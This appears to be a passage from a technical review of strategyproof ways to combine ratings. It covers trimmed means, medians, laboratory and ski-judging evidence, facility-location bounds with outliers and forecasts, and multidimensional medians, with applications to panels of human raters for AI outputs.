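Here $c'$ is the marginal cost of distortion and $\bar c$ is the average cost per point. For the third row, $c'(2)$ is 4 and $\bar c(2)$ is (12 + 4)/2 = 8, so the best share is exactly a quarter. As the fixed cost grows, the best share approaches a half, which gives the median. In this example the formula applies once the fixed cost exceeds 4. For fixed costs between 1 and 4, Hernando-Veciana proves that any trimming lowers the cost of manipulation below its level under the plain mean.

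The row that applies to a panel of raters depends on how the developer polices it. Typing 10 takes no more effort than typing 7, so without checks the variable cost is close to zero. The main cost is the fixed cost of obtaining each account and getting it through any screening, which favours the median. If the developer instead investigates raters more aggressively the further they stray from the others, large distortions become disproportionately risky. A manipulator who already has plenty of accounts would then spread small changes across them, and the mean would resist this best. A manipulator who can reach only a few accounts is easier to stop. If they control 10 accounts out of 100 and the honest raters all agree, dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the ratings blocks the attack completely.

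The model also covers accounts that cost different amounts to corrupt. If only fixed costs matter, the best rule is a median that weights each report in proportion to the cost of corrupting it. For example, a vetted rater who costs ten times as much to bribe as an anonymous one should get ten times the weight. The manipulator then pays the same for each unit of influence, whichever accounts they target.

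The trimming formula assumes that all honest reports are identical or nearly identical. This is reasonable for the price of one asset on several exchanges, but not for raters who disagree about what a good answer is. The manipulator in the model is also an outsider with no report of their own, so these results do not describe ordinary raters' incentives. Resisting an outsider can even conflict with encouraging raters to report honestly. In the first row, the mean resists the outsider best, but it gives individual raters a reason to exaggerate.

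### Trimming in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested their predictions on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100. Every member had a different ideal number, which the whole group could see, and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the result. The result was the mean of the group's votes for one third of the students, the Olympic mean for another third and the median for the rest. Students could see their group's votes and change their own until time ran out.

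| Average distance between vote and ideal number | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All group members | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |
| The member with the middle ideal number | 16.98 | 14.27 | 2.78 |
| The two members with the most extreme ideal numbers | 18.68 | 16.79 | 18.60 |

Dropping one vote from each end barely improved honesty overall, and the improvement was not statistically significant. However, the members at the extremes exaggerated less under the Olympic mean than under the mean. This fits the earlier example, in which the outermost raters had nothing to gain from exaggerating unless someone else did so first. As the theory predicts, the average distance between the result and the middle member's ideal number fell from about 17 under the mean to 13 under the Olympic mean and 2 under the median.

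Even under the median, the members at the extremes voted almost 19 points away from what they wanted. Any vote on their own side of the median had the same effect on the result. The result was close to what honest voting would have given, even though individual votes were often far from honest.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found a similar pattern. They had 120 participants in Karlsruhe, in groups of five, divide 100 units of money among three projects. Some groups used the mean. The others used the median for each project, scaled so that the amounts added up to 100, which makes the rule no longer fully strategyproof. Across 2,880 decisions, 19 percent of votes under the median rule exactly matched the voter's true preference, compared with 6 percent under the mean. Participants also earned more under the median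 rule, averaging 39.27 units per round compared with 33.33 under the mean.

Voters under the mean became less honest with experience. When participants did not know the others' preferences, the share of sincere votes fell from 21 percent in the first round to about 2 percent in the fifth. Under the median rule, most of the insincerity was harmless, as about 60 percent of all votes were as good for the voter as any alternative would have been if the rest of the group had been honest. In two of the four set-ups, one participant could have gained by exploiting the scaling, but the calculation was difficult and nobody managed it. A developer therefore cannot fully predict how people will behave from whether a rule can be manipulated in theory, because people have to find the profitable lie, which is easy under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann did not test any rule between the mean and the median,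 so the evidence on partial trimming comes from the Cyprus experiment.

### Ski judges before and after trimming

Laboratory participants play for small sums and have no professional reputation to protect. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied professional judges, who do have reputations to protect, in the Olympic event of freeski halfpipe. Judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, each panel had five judges and all five scores counted. The International Ski Federation then enlarged the panel to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began to drop the highest and lowest scores. The researchers collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs from the 2012/13 to 2023/24 seasons. They looked for favouritism by comparing the scores of judges who shared a skier's nationality with those of the other judges on the same panel.

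| | All scores counted | Highest and lowest dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points from a compatriot judge, men | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Extra points from a compatriot judge, women | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Extra points after statistical adjustment, all runs | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Compatriot gave the highest score, men | 28.1% (20% expected without bias) | 19.4% (16.7% expected) |
| Compatriot gave the highest score, women | 27.9% (20% expected) | 21.2% (16.7% expected) |

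The adjusted figures compare scores for the same run and allow for how strict each judge generally was in each season. They show clear favouritism before the change and none that the researchers could distinguish from zero afterwards. However, the fall of 0.24 points was not statistically significant, and its margin of error extends from a fall of more than half a point to a slight rise. Favouritism fell significantly in the men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but hardly changed in the women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468.

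Several things changed along with the rule. The panel grew from five judges to six, which can shrink the measured gap without any judge behaving differently, since a new judge who happens to agree with the compatriot raises the average of the others. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could reduce the gap by at most 20 percent, whereas the estimated reduction was 66 percent. The published results now also show whose scores the rule dropped. From around the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert warned the head judge of large gaps between scores. The alert does not seem to have made judges converge in general, because scores for the same run remained about as spread out as before. But the study does not compare these results with a similar sport that kept its rules throughout. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always trimmed its scores, might have shown whether favouritism was declining anyway.

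If the fall is real, the arithmetic of trimming does not explain it well. Average favouritism before the change was well under one point, while two judges' scores for the same run typically differed by 2.4 points, so a score with a small bonus for a compatriot would often have survived trimming. The bonus would then have counted for more, because an extra point adds 0.2 to the average of five scores but 0.25 to the average of the four left when the rule drops two out of six. A judge who cared only about helping a compatriot therefore had little reason to stop.

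Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges care about their reputations. A judge who wants to seem unbiased wants their score to count, and the surest way to do that is to score the run as the others probably will. The most effective way to help a compatriot is to give a very high score, but the published results then mark that score as dropped. On this account, the public marking of dropped scores discourages favouritism, and a panel that trimmed in secret would lose most of the benefit. The Cyprus experiment is consistent with this, because its participants had no reputation at stake and one level of trimming barely changed their honesty. But they could also see everyone's ideal numbers and practise for 80 rounds, so the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

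Concern for reputation gave banks a motive to misreport their borrowing costs to LIBOR. Their submissions were available to the market, so a bank that reported high costs risked looking weak. Eisl and colleagues recount press reports from 2008 that banks had submitted low rates for this reason. Banks also had a motive to misreport because they could profit from moving the benchmark.

The reputational effect has a further drawback for raters who label AI outputs, because the fear of losing work discourages exaggeration but also pushes sincere dissenters to agree with the others. The ski data show little sign of such conformity, though those judges were applying shared criteria to the same performance. In *Consensus Seeking*, Franaszek and Lewandowski analyse a voting rule that excludes the juror furthest from the average, and find that it encourages jurors to align with that average. They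 expect the rule to reduce manipulation when jurors' preferences are already close together, which is not the case for raters with different values.

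## Leaving outliers out of the objective: why the guarantee gets worse

A designer who worries about extreme raters can keep every report but leave a few raters out of the objective. Deligkas and colleagues ask how well a strategyproof rule can then serve the rest. If the goal is a low total distance, the best available guarantee generally gets worse as the designer leaves out more raters, even though the rule has fewer people to please.

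### The model

There are n raters on a line. Rater i has an ideal point $p_i$, submits a report, and wants the outcome y to be as close to $p_i$ as possible. The designer announces the rule and the number z of raters to leave out. The trimmed social cost of an outcome is the sum of its distances from the n − z raters nearest to it:

$$SC_z(y)=\min_{|S|=n-z}\;\sum_{i\in S}|y-p_i|$$

S stands for any group of n − z raters, and the minimum selects the group nearest to y.

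Who counts as an outlier depends on the outcome. With ideal points at 0, 5 and 10 and z = 1, the objective leaves out the rater at 10 if the outcome is 4, and the rater at 0 if it is 6. Leaving raters out of the sum does not change what they want, so Moulin's theorem applies for any z, and the strategyproof rules are still the medians with phantom points.

Deligkas and colleagues judge these rules by their approximation ratio, which is the cost of the rule's outcome divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case over all sets of ideal points. A rule with a ratio of 1 is always optimal, and a rule with a ratio of 2 never costs more than twice the minimum. If the lowest possible cost is zero and the rule's outcome has a positive cost, the ratio is unbounded. Several of the proofs depend on this case.

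### Leaving out half the raters

When z is at least half of n, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio. For example, suppose z = 2 and four raters have ideal points 0, 0, 10 and 10. The objective counts only the two raters nearest the outcome, so it is zero at 0 and 10 and positive everywhere else. A rule with a bounded ratio must therefore return 0 or 10.

Suppose the rule returns 10, but one of the raters at 10 actually wants 11. If that rater reports 11, the only two ideal points that coincide are at 0, so the rule has to return 0, which is 11 away from what the rater wants. By reporting 10 instead, the rater restores the earlier reports and gets an outcome only 1 away. If the rule had returned 0 for the original reports, a rater at 0 who actually wants −1 could gain in the same way by reporting 0. When the designer can leave out half the raters, either of two equal camps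 can be the outliers, and a tiny change in one report can decide which.

The impossibility has one exception, z = n − 1, where only the nearest rater counts. Any order statistic then achieves a distance of zero because it always lands on some rater's ideal point. With two or three raters, this exception covers every z that is at least half of n. The impossibility therefore begins at four raters and holds for every z from n/2 (rounded up) to n − 2. The remaining results concern z below n/2.

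### The total distance

For these smaller values of z, the best strategyproof rule is the ordinary median. When n is even, Deligkas and colleagues use the lower of the two middle reports. The ratio is

$$\frac{n}{n-2z}\ \text{ for even } n,\qquad \frac{n-1}{n-2z+1}\ \text{ for odd } n$$

In a large group, the ratio is about 1.25 if the designer leaves out a tenth of the raters, 2 for a quarter, 3 for a third and 10 for 45 percent.

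The median's ratio cannot be higher than this. Let m be the median, and suppose that the best outcome lies a distance d above it. Of the n − z raters whom the best outcome counts, L are at or below m and R are above it. Each of the L raters is exactly d closer to m than to the best outcome, and each of the R raters is at most d further from m than from the best outcome. Over this group, the median's total distance is therefore at most (R − L)d more than the best outcome's. The best outcome's total distance is at least Ld, because the L raters are all at least d away from it. Together, these bounds give a ratio of at most R/L when R is at least L. Otherwise, the median's total distance is no more than the best outcome's. Counting the n − z raters nearest to m instead cannot increase the median's total distance, so the bound still holds.

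When n is even, at least n/2 raters are at or below m, and the best outcome leaves out at most z of them. L is therefore at least n/2 − z, so R is at most n/2. Dividing the bound on R by the bound on L gives the formula. The same argument works for odd n and for a best outcome below the median.

Some sets of ideal points push the median to this limit. For example, z raters could be far away on the left, with n/2 − z raters at 0 and the other n/2 at 1. The median is then 0, but the best outcome for the raters counted in the objective is 1. The table gives the result for 100 raters.

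| Raters left out (z) | Raters at 0 | Raters at 1 | Trimmed cost of the median, 0 | Trimmed cost of the best outcome, 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 49 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

A different choice of phantom points would not improve the ratio. If all the phantom points coincide, the rule ignores the raters and its ratio is unbounded. Otherwise, two neighbouring phantom points have a gap between them. When all the ideal points lie inside that gap, the rule returns the k-th smallest report for some fixed k. If k is z or less, and k raters are at one point on the left with everyone else at one point on the right, the objective is zero at the right point, but the rule returns the left point. The mirror image of this case rules out values of k above n − z. For any k in between, the arrangement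 in the table or its mirror image, shrunk to fit the gap, gives at least the ratio in the formula.

With an odd number of raters, leaving out one doesn't worsen the guarantee, since the formula gives exactly 1. An even number of raters remains, so every outcome between their two middle ideal points is equally good for them as a group. The median of all the raters lies in that range whichever rater the designer leaves out.

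### A worse ratio without a worse outcome

These results don't show that leaving people out harms the raters. For example, five raters with ideal points at −10, −10, 0, 1 and 1 have a median of 0 for every z. The table compares the cost of that outcome with the cost of an outcome of 1.

| Raters left out (z) | Cost of the median, 0 | Cost of an outcome of 1 | Lowest possible cost | Median's cost divided by the lowest |
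|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unbounded |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None (both are zero) |

With z = 2, the median has a trimmed cost of 2 and the best outcome has a trimmed cost of 1, so the ratio is 2, the maximum the formula allows. The median has not moved, but its trimmed cost has fallen from 22 to 2. The trimmed cost of a given outcome cannot rise with z, because a larger z only removes distances from the sum. The ratio gets worse because the lowest possible trimmed cost falls even faster. For each z, the benchmark uses the outcome that best suits the remaining raters, and a strategyproof rule cannot always choose that outcome.

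The whole group would not be better off either if the designer matched the benchmark. Moving the outcome from 0 to 1 halves the trimmed cost but raises the full social cost from 22 to 23, because the outcome moves one point closer to two raters and one point further from the other three. The median always minimises the full social cost, however many raters the designer leaves out.

The ratio therefore measures how far the outcome can fall short of the benchmark when the designer has to ask raters for their ideal points and wants them to have no reason to lie. A designer who already knew everyone's true ideal point could reach the benchmark exactly. Because the benchmark changes with z, the ratios of 1.25 at z = 10 and 1.67 at z = 20 compare the median with two different benchmarks and do not imply that the outcome is worse at z = 20.

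They are also worst cases. If the ideal points are evenly spaced, the median is optimal for every z below n/2. The ratio is high only when the outliers are mostly on one side and the remaining raters are split so that the median falls on the smaller side. In the five-rater example, if one of the raters at −10 were at 12 instead, the ideal points would be −10, 0, 1, 1 and 12, and the median of 1 would also be the best outcome for z = 2.

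For the total distance, then, a designer who requires strategyproofness and has no other information gains nothing by choosing a z, because the median is the best rule in every case. This weakens one argument for leaving people out. Sophie Klumper, a co-author of Deligkas, presented the work in Amsterdam. According to the abstract, in *8 May 2026, Computational Social Choice Seminar, Sophie Klumper* (2026) from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), leaving out malicious or extreme participants can prevent them from having a disproportionate influence on the result. But the median already limits their influence, and leaving them out of the total does not change the rule.

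### Choosing the trimmed optimum directly

A designer could drop the median and instead return whichever point has the lowest trimmed cost according to the reports. Suppose five raters have ideal points at 0, 3, 5, 7.5 and 9, and z = 2. The three raters who count must be neighbours on the line, so there are only three groups to compare. The best outcome for each group is its middle rater's ideal point.

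| Raters who count | Outcome | Cost with honest reports | Cost if the rater at 3 reports 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest three | 3 (or 4.9 after the lie) | 5 | 5 |
| The middle three | 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| The highest three | 7.5 | 4 | 4 |

With honest reports, the highest three form the tightest group and the rule returns 7.5, which is 4.5 away from the rater at 3. If that rater reports 4.9 instead, the middle three become the tightest group and the outcome moves to 5, which is 2 away from the rater's true position. Any report above 3.5 and up to 5 has the same effect.

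Exaggerating helps a rater under the mean but not here, because a report of 0 leaves the outcome at 7.5. The rater gains instead by appearing more moderate than they are, which makes a nearby group look tighter. The rule therefore fails the uncompromising condition, which every strategyproof rule of Moulin's kind satisfies. Under that condition, changing a report from 3 to 4.9 should not affect the outcome, because both are below 7.5.

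In this example, the lie raises the true trimmed cost from 4 to 4.5 but lowers the full social cost from 16 to 13.5, because it happens to move the outcome to the median. Other lies raise both costs. With ideal points at 0, 3.6, 5, 7.5 and 9.5, the honest outcome is 5. The rater at 9.5 can move it to 7.5 by reporting 8, which raises the trimmed cost from 3.9 to 4.5 and the full social cost from 13.4 to 15.9.

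Raters have a stronger incentive to look moderate if they act together. Suppose the two lowest of the first five raters agree to report one number below 5, and the two highest agree to report another above 5. The rule returns whichever number is closer to 5, because the pair that reports it forms the tightest group with the middle rater. Each pair then gains by moving slightly closer to 5 than the other, until all the reports are nearly 5. Someone who later used these reports as data would find a consensus that did not exist. Under a trimmed mean, the same raters would have gone to opposite ends of the scale.

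A manipulable rule can still produce good outcomes if few people manipulate it. Gruszecki and Anshelevich (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars*, study a neighbouring problem in which everyone counts towards the total distance, but only k of the n participants may lie. The rule chooses from a fixed list of possible locations and picks the one with the lowest total distance according to the reports. When k is below n/2, every Nash equilibrium has a cost within a factor of

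$$\frac{n+2k}{n-2k}$$

of the optimum. With ten possible liars among 100 people, this factor is 1.5. On a line, the factor for strong equilibria is (n + k)/(n − k), or about 1.22 in the same case, and 5/3 if a quarter of the people may lie. No strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee better than a factor of 3 when it must choose from a fixed list, even on a line. Insisting on strategyproofness can thus cost more than tolerating a few liars.

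The comparison is only suggestive for trimmed costs. Deligkas and colleagues study only strategyproof rules, so they don't bound the outcomes that the trimmed optimum would produce in equilibrium. Gruszecki and Anshelevich include everyone in the objective, so a liar in their model can shift the outcome but can't change who is counted.

### The largest distance

Some designers care less about the total distance than about the worst-off rater. One extreme rater can then shift the optimum a lot. With ideal points at 4, 4, 5, 5 and 10, the outcome that minimizes the largest distance to any rater is 7, although four of the five raters want 5 or less. If the designer leaves out the rater at 10, the best outcome is 4.5. The case for leaving raters out is therefore much stronger under this objective than under total distance.

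Deligkas and colleagues prove that the best possible ratio for strategyproof rules without randomness is 2 for every z below n/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz had already established the same ratio with nobody left out, so this guarantee does not get worse. Any order statistic from the (z + 1)-th smallest report to the (n − z)-th, including the median, achieves a ratio of 2.

To see why, let the best outcome be the one that minimizes the largest distance to the n − z raters it counts, and let r be that distance. Let y be the report that the rule returns. At least z + 1 raters are at or below y, and at least z + 1 are at or above it. The best outcome leaves out only z raters, so it counts at least one rater from each group. If the best outcome is above y, the counted rater at or below y is at least as far from it as y is. If it is below y, the same holds for the counted rater at or above y. Every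 counted rater is within r of the best outcome, so y is too. Every counted rater is therefore within 2r of y.

Three raters at 0, 5 and 10 show that no strategyproof rule can have a ratio below 2 when z = 1. The best outcomes are 2.5, which leaves out the rater at 10, and 7.5, which leaves out the rater at 0. Each has a largest distance of 2.5 to the remaining raters. Returning 0, 5 or 10 gives a largest distance of 5, so a rule with a ratio below 2 must return a point strictly between 0 and 5 or strictly between 5 and 10. Suppose it returns a point below 5. If the rater at 10 reports 5 instead, two reports are the same and the smallest possible largest distance, measured from the reports, is zero, so the rule must return exactly 5. That is closer to 10 than the honest outcome was, so the rater gains by lying. If the rule had returned a point above 5, the rater at 0 could have gained by reporting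 5.

Leaving people out removes two improvements that are available when everyone counts. One is randomness. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), a survey, describes a lottery by Procaccia and Tennenholtz that improves the ratio from 2 to 1.5. The lottery returns the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. If the highest rater exaggerates by 2 points, the midpoint moves 1 point closer to that rater's ideal, an expected gain of 0.5. But the highest report is now 2 points too high, an expected loss of 0.5, so the exaggeration gains nothing on average. *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) notes that 1.5 is the best possible ratio on a line even with two participants.

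A lottery is strategyproof in expectation if no rater can reduce their expected distance from the outcome by lying. Deligkas and colleagues prove that with three raters and z = 1, no such lottery has a guarantee below 2. In the earlier example with raters at 0, 5 and 10, the rater at 10 can report 5 and make the rule return 5 for certain. The lottery for honest reports must be at least as good for this rater, so its outcome is on average at most 5 from 10, and therefore at least 5 from 0.

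Now suppose the rater at 0 reports 4.9. The outcome's average distance from 0 must still be at least 5, or the rater would gain by lying. If the ideal points really were 4.9, 5 and 10, the best outcome would be 4.95, with a largest distance of 0.05 among the two raters who count. Always returning 5 gives a largest distance of 0.1, twice the minimum. The best lottery that keeps the average distance from 0 at 5 or more gives about 0.098 on average, which is 1.96 times the minimum. This ratio approaches 2 as the report approaches 5.

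The 2025 proof covers only three raters. The abstract ILLC gives for Klumper's 2026 talk states the bound for lotteries without limiting it to three raters. It also reports matching upper and lower bounds for the rules it covers, including randomised ones.

The other lost improvement comes from predictions. Suppose the designer has a forecast of the best outcome, perhaps from an earlier panel, but does not know whether to trust it. The consistency of a rule that uses the forecast is its ratio when the forecast is perfect, and its robustness is its ratio when the forecast may be arbitrarily bad. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (2025) describes a strategyproof rule for the case where everyone counts. The rule returns the forecast if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise returns whichever of those two reports is nearer to the forecast. For the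 largest distance, its consistency is 1 and its robustness is 2, so the rule can benefit from a good forecast without weakening the guarantee when the forecast is bad.

This is impossible with outliers. Given raters at 0, 5 and 10 and a perfect forecast, a rule with a consistency below 2 must again return a point strictly between 0 and 5 or strictly between 5 and 10. Suppose it returns a point below 5, and the rater at 10 then moves to 5 while the forecast stays the same. Strategyproofness keeps the outcome where it was, although an outcome of 5 would now have a cost of 0. The ratio is therefore unbounded, so the rule has no robustness. Deligkas and colleagues report the same negative result for a forecast of how many outliers lie on each side, and even for a forecast of which raters are outliers.

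### Lotteries and forecasts for the total distance

Both tools do help when the goal is a low total distance. With an even number of raters, the designer can toss a coin to choose between the two middle reports. Nobody can gain by lying, because each of the two reports is an order statistic. The coin helps because the arrangement of raters that is worst for one middle report is less bad for the other. With four raters at −10, 0, 1 and 1 and z = 1, the lower middle report, 0, has a trimmed cost of 2, and the upper one has a trimmed cost of 1, the minimum. The coin toss has an average trimmed cost of 1.5. For four raters and z = 1, the coin toss has a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2 for the lower middle report.

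No lottery that is strategyproof in expectation can do better in this case. Take four raters at 0, 3, 6 and 9. The outcome's distances from 0 and 9 always add up to at least 9, so at least one of them averages 4.5 or more. Suppose it is the distance from 9. If the rater at 9 reports 6 instead, the expected distance from 9 must still be at least 4.5, or the rater would gain by misreporting. For ideal points of 0, 3, 6 and 6, the lowest trimmed cost is 3, at an outcome of 6. But the trimmed cost of any outcome is at least its distance from 9, so the lottery's expected trimmed cost is at least 4.5, or 1.5 times the minimum. The same argument applies in mirror image if the distance from 0 averages 4.5 or more.

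When the number of raters is odd, there is only one middle report, and it is less clear whether lotteries help. Deligkas and colleagues prove that no lottery beats the median's ratio of 2 for five raters and z = 2, but they leave the general question for odd numbers open.

A forecast can help more than randomization. Deligkas and colleagues' In-Range rule uses the fact that only some reports can be the trimmed optimum. With seven raters and z = 2, five raters count, and the best outcome is the middle one of those five. That is the third smallest report if both outliers are high, the fourth if one is high and one is low, and the fifth if both are low. In-Range returns the forecast if it lies between the third and fifth reports, and otherwise returns the nearer of the two. This is the same as taking the median of the seven reports plus two phantom points at the forecast and three at each end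 of the line, so the rule is strategyproof.

For seven raters and z = 2, a perfect forecast gives a ratio of 1, and the worst possible forecast gives a ratio of 4. The median guarantees 1.5 without any forecast. The designer is therefore betting on the quality of the forecast. When n is at least 3z, In-Range has a consistency of 1, and its robustness is

$$\frac{n+z-1}{n-3z+1}\ \text{ for odd } n-z,\qquad \frac{n+z-2}{n-3z+2}\ \text{ for even } n-z$$

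No deterministic strategyproof rule that is optimal under a perfect forecast has better robustness than this. A forecast of intermediate quality gives an intermediate guarantee. For example, if the forecast's objective value is 1.2 times the minimum, In-Range's is at most 1.2 times the minimum too.

The table compares these rules for 100 raters.

| Raters left out (z) | Lower middle report | Coin toss between the middle reports | In-Range, perfect forecast | In-Range, worst forecast |
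|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1 | 2.81 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.73 | 2 | 59 |
| 49 | 50 | 37.25 | 24.5 | 50 |

When more than a third of the raters are left out, even a perfect forecast no longer guarantees the optimum. The example of −10, −10, 0, 1 and 1 shows why, since it leaves out two of the five raters (z = 2). The best outcome is 1. Suppose the forecast is also 1, and a rule follows it at least part of the way and returns something above 0. If the two raters at −10 then move to 0, one after the other, they stay below the outcome, so a strategyproof rule cannot react. Three of the five raters are now at 0, so an outcome of 0 would have zero total distance from the raters that count, and the rule's ratio to the optimum is unbounded. To avoid this, a rule must ignore the forecast and return 0 in the original case, where the total distance is twice the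 minimum.

For this reason, In-Range never returns a point below the (z + 1)-th smallest report or above the (n − z)-th. When n is below 3z, this restriction excludes some reports that could be optimal. With five raters and z = 2, In-Range can return only the median, so the forecast has no effect.

A designer who partly trusts the forecast can narrow the range within which In-Range follows it. With 100 raters and z = 20, the full range runs from the 41st to the 60th report. Narrowing it to the 46th to 55th raises the ratio under a perfect forecast from 1 to about 1.29, but lowers the ratio under the worst forecast from 2.81 to about 2.08. Narrowing it to the two middle reports lowers the worst case to 1.67, the same as for the median. *The gap and the gain* (Klumper, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, likewise concludes that forecasts improve the guarantee for the total distance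 but not for the largest distance.

All of these results assume that the forecast is fixed before the raters report. If a designer computed it from the same raters' reports, for instance by using the trimmed optimum as the forecast, raters would again have an incentive to look moderate. With seven raters and z = 2, the trimmed optimum always lies in the range where In-Range follows the forecast, so the rule would return the trimmed optimum. If the ideal points were 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 8.5, honest reports would give an outcome of 7, and the rater at 2 could move it to 5 by reporting 4.

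## When judgments have more than one dimension

Raters often judge responses on several scales at once. Each report and the outcome are then vectors, with one number per scale. This makes the middle report ambiguous, because the rater in the middle on one scale may be at the end of another. Two common ways to extend the median to this case give the same result on a single scale, but on several scales one rewards honesty and the other minimises the total distance to the reports.

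Suppose three raters each say, on scales from 0 to 10, how much humour and technical detail an assistant's answers should contain. Their ideal points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median takes the median on each scale separately. The humour scores are 0, 10 and 0, and the detail scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the outcome is (0, 0).

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. Here it is about (0.29, 0.45), with a total distance of 10.88, compared with 11 for (0, 0). It is as if every rater pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away it is, and the outcome settles where the pulls cancel.

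### When separate medians keep raters honest

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if raters' preferences are single-peaked on each scale and separable, meaning that a rater's ranking of the values on one scale does not depend on the values chosen on the others. As with a single scale, a lie can only move each median away from the rater's ideal value, which makes the rater worse off under these preferences.

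Conversely, Border and Jordan prove that if preferences are separable, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity splits into one rule per scale, each of the kind Moulin described. *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026) restates this result for rules that treat everyone alike, which take the median of the reports and a set of phantom points on each scale.

Separability is easy to violate. For example, a rater may enjoy jokes in plain answers but find them irritating in technical ones. Suppose this rater's ideal answer scores 6 for humour and 3 for detail, but the other raters have already fixed the detail score at 8. At that level of detail, the rater would prefer a humour score of 2. If the other two humour reports are 1 and 9, honestly reporting 6 gives a median of 6, so the rater can get the preferred score by falsely reporting 2.

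Border and Jordan prove that if preferences may depart even slightly from separability, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships, in which one rater always gets their ideal point. For example, suppose rater 1 chooses the humour score and rater 2 chooses the detail score. Rater 1 wants humour to be 5 when detail is 5, and 0.2 lower for each extra point of detail. To keep rater 1 honest, the rule must lower humour by that amount as detail rises, but this lets rater 2 influence humour too. Rater 2 wants the scores to be as close as possible, in straight-line distance, to 3 for humour and 5 for detail. Reporting 5.4 for detail instead of 5 lowers humour from 5 to 4.92 and reduces the distance from 2 to 1.96.

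If every rater linked the two scales in the same known way, the developer could redefine the scales to make preferences separable. Border and Jordan do not settle how much their result depends on raters linking the scales differently.

### What the coordinate-wise median costs

The coordinate-wise median can miss the lowest total distance, though not by much on two scales. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, show that its approximation ratio for an odd number n of raters is

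$$\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1}$$

With two scales and three raters, the coordinate-wise median's total distance from the ratings can be up to about 1.12 times the geometric median's. This worst-case ratio approaches 1.41 as the group grows. For example, if three raters report (1, 0), (5, 0) and (3, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (3, 0), with a total distance of 5, while the geometric median is (3, 1), with a total distance of 4.47. No other strategyproof rule that treats raters alike and doesn't use randomness has a better worst-case ratio. With d scales, the ratio is at most √d.

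A more serious problem with the coordinate-wise median is that every rater may prefer the same alternative to its result. With an odd number of raters who care about straight-line distance, this cannot happen on two scales, but it can on three. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) give an example in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. Three people divide a budget between three projects, and each wants to spend everything on a different one. The median for every project is zero, so the rule spends nothing. The geometric median gives each project a third, which is closer to what each person wants. The three could also get this result from the coordinate-wise median by all reporting equal shares, so a group can sometimes gain by lying together. Scaling the medians up to the full budget, as Puppe and Rollmann did in their experiment, cannot help when they are all zero.

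Some rules for dividing a budget are strategyproof if each person's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual shares and that person's ideal shares. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) notes that minimising the total of these losses is one such rule. Because this rule can neglect minorities, other researchers developed rules with phantom points that move together until the medians add up to the budget. One of these rules divides the money in proportion to support when each person backs a single project.

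The coordinate-wise median also depends on which scales the developer chooses. If the reports are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), it is (1, 1). If the developer instead asks for the sum of the two scores and the difference between them, the medians are 3 and 0, which correspond to (1.5, 1.5). The geometric median is the same either way, provided the developer still measures distance in terms of the original scores.

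### A case from peer review

Conference reviewers often agree on a paper's strengths but disagree about how much each strength matters. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, propose learning one function f that turns scores for criteria such as originality and technical quality into an overall recommendation. A higher score on any criterion must never lower the recommendation. If reviewer i gives paper a the recommendation $y_{ia}$, and $x_a$ contains the paper's criteria scores, the method chooses f to minimise

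$$\left\{\sum_i\left[\sum_a |y_{ia}-f(x_a)|^p\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

The number p determines how the method combines one reviewer's disagreements across papers, and q determines how it combines the totals for different reviewers.

Each reviewer's loss is the distance between their list of recommendations and the list that f produces. Reviewers therefore want the community to adopt their standards. The model does not cover a reviewer who would misapply those standards to get a rival's paper rejected.

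Noothigattu and colleagues require three properties. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, that must be its final recommendation. If one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's at every position, its final recommendation must be at least as high. The method must also be strategyproof. Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three, which means minimising the sum of absolute differences and giving each paper the median of its recommendations.

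Setting p = 2 and q = 1 gives the geometric median, which fails the second requirement. The humour and detail scores from the first example can stand for three reviewers' recommendations for two papers. The first paper receives 10, 0 and 0, and the second receives 1, 0 and 0. The first paper should do at least as well, but the geometric median gives it 0.29 and the second 0.45. Noothigattu and colleagues show the same reversal with 2 in place of 10. Values of q above 1 reward exaggeration, as the ordinary mean does.

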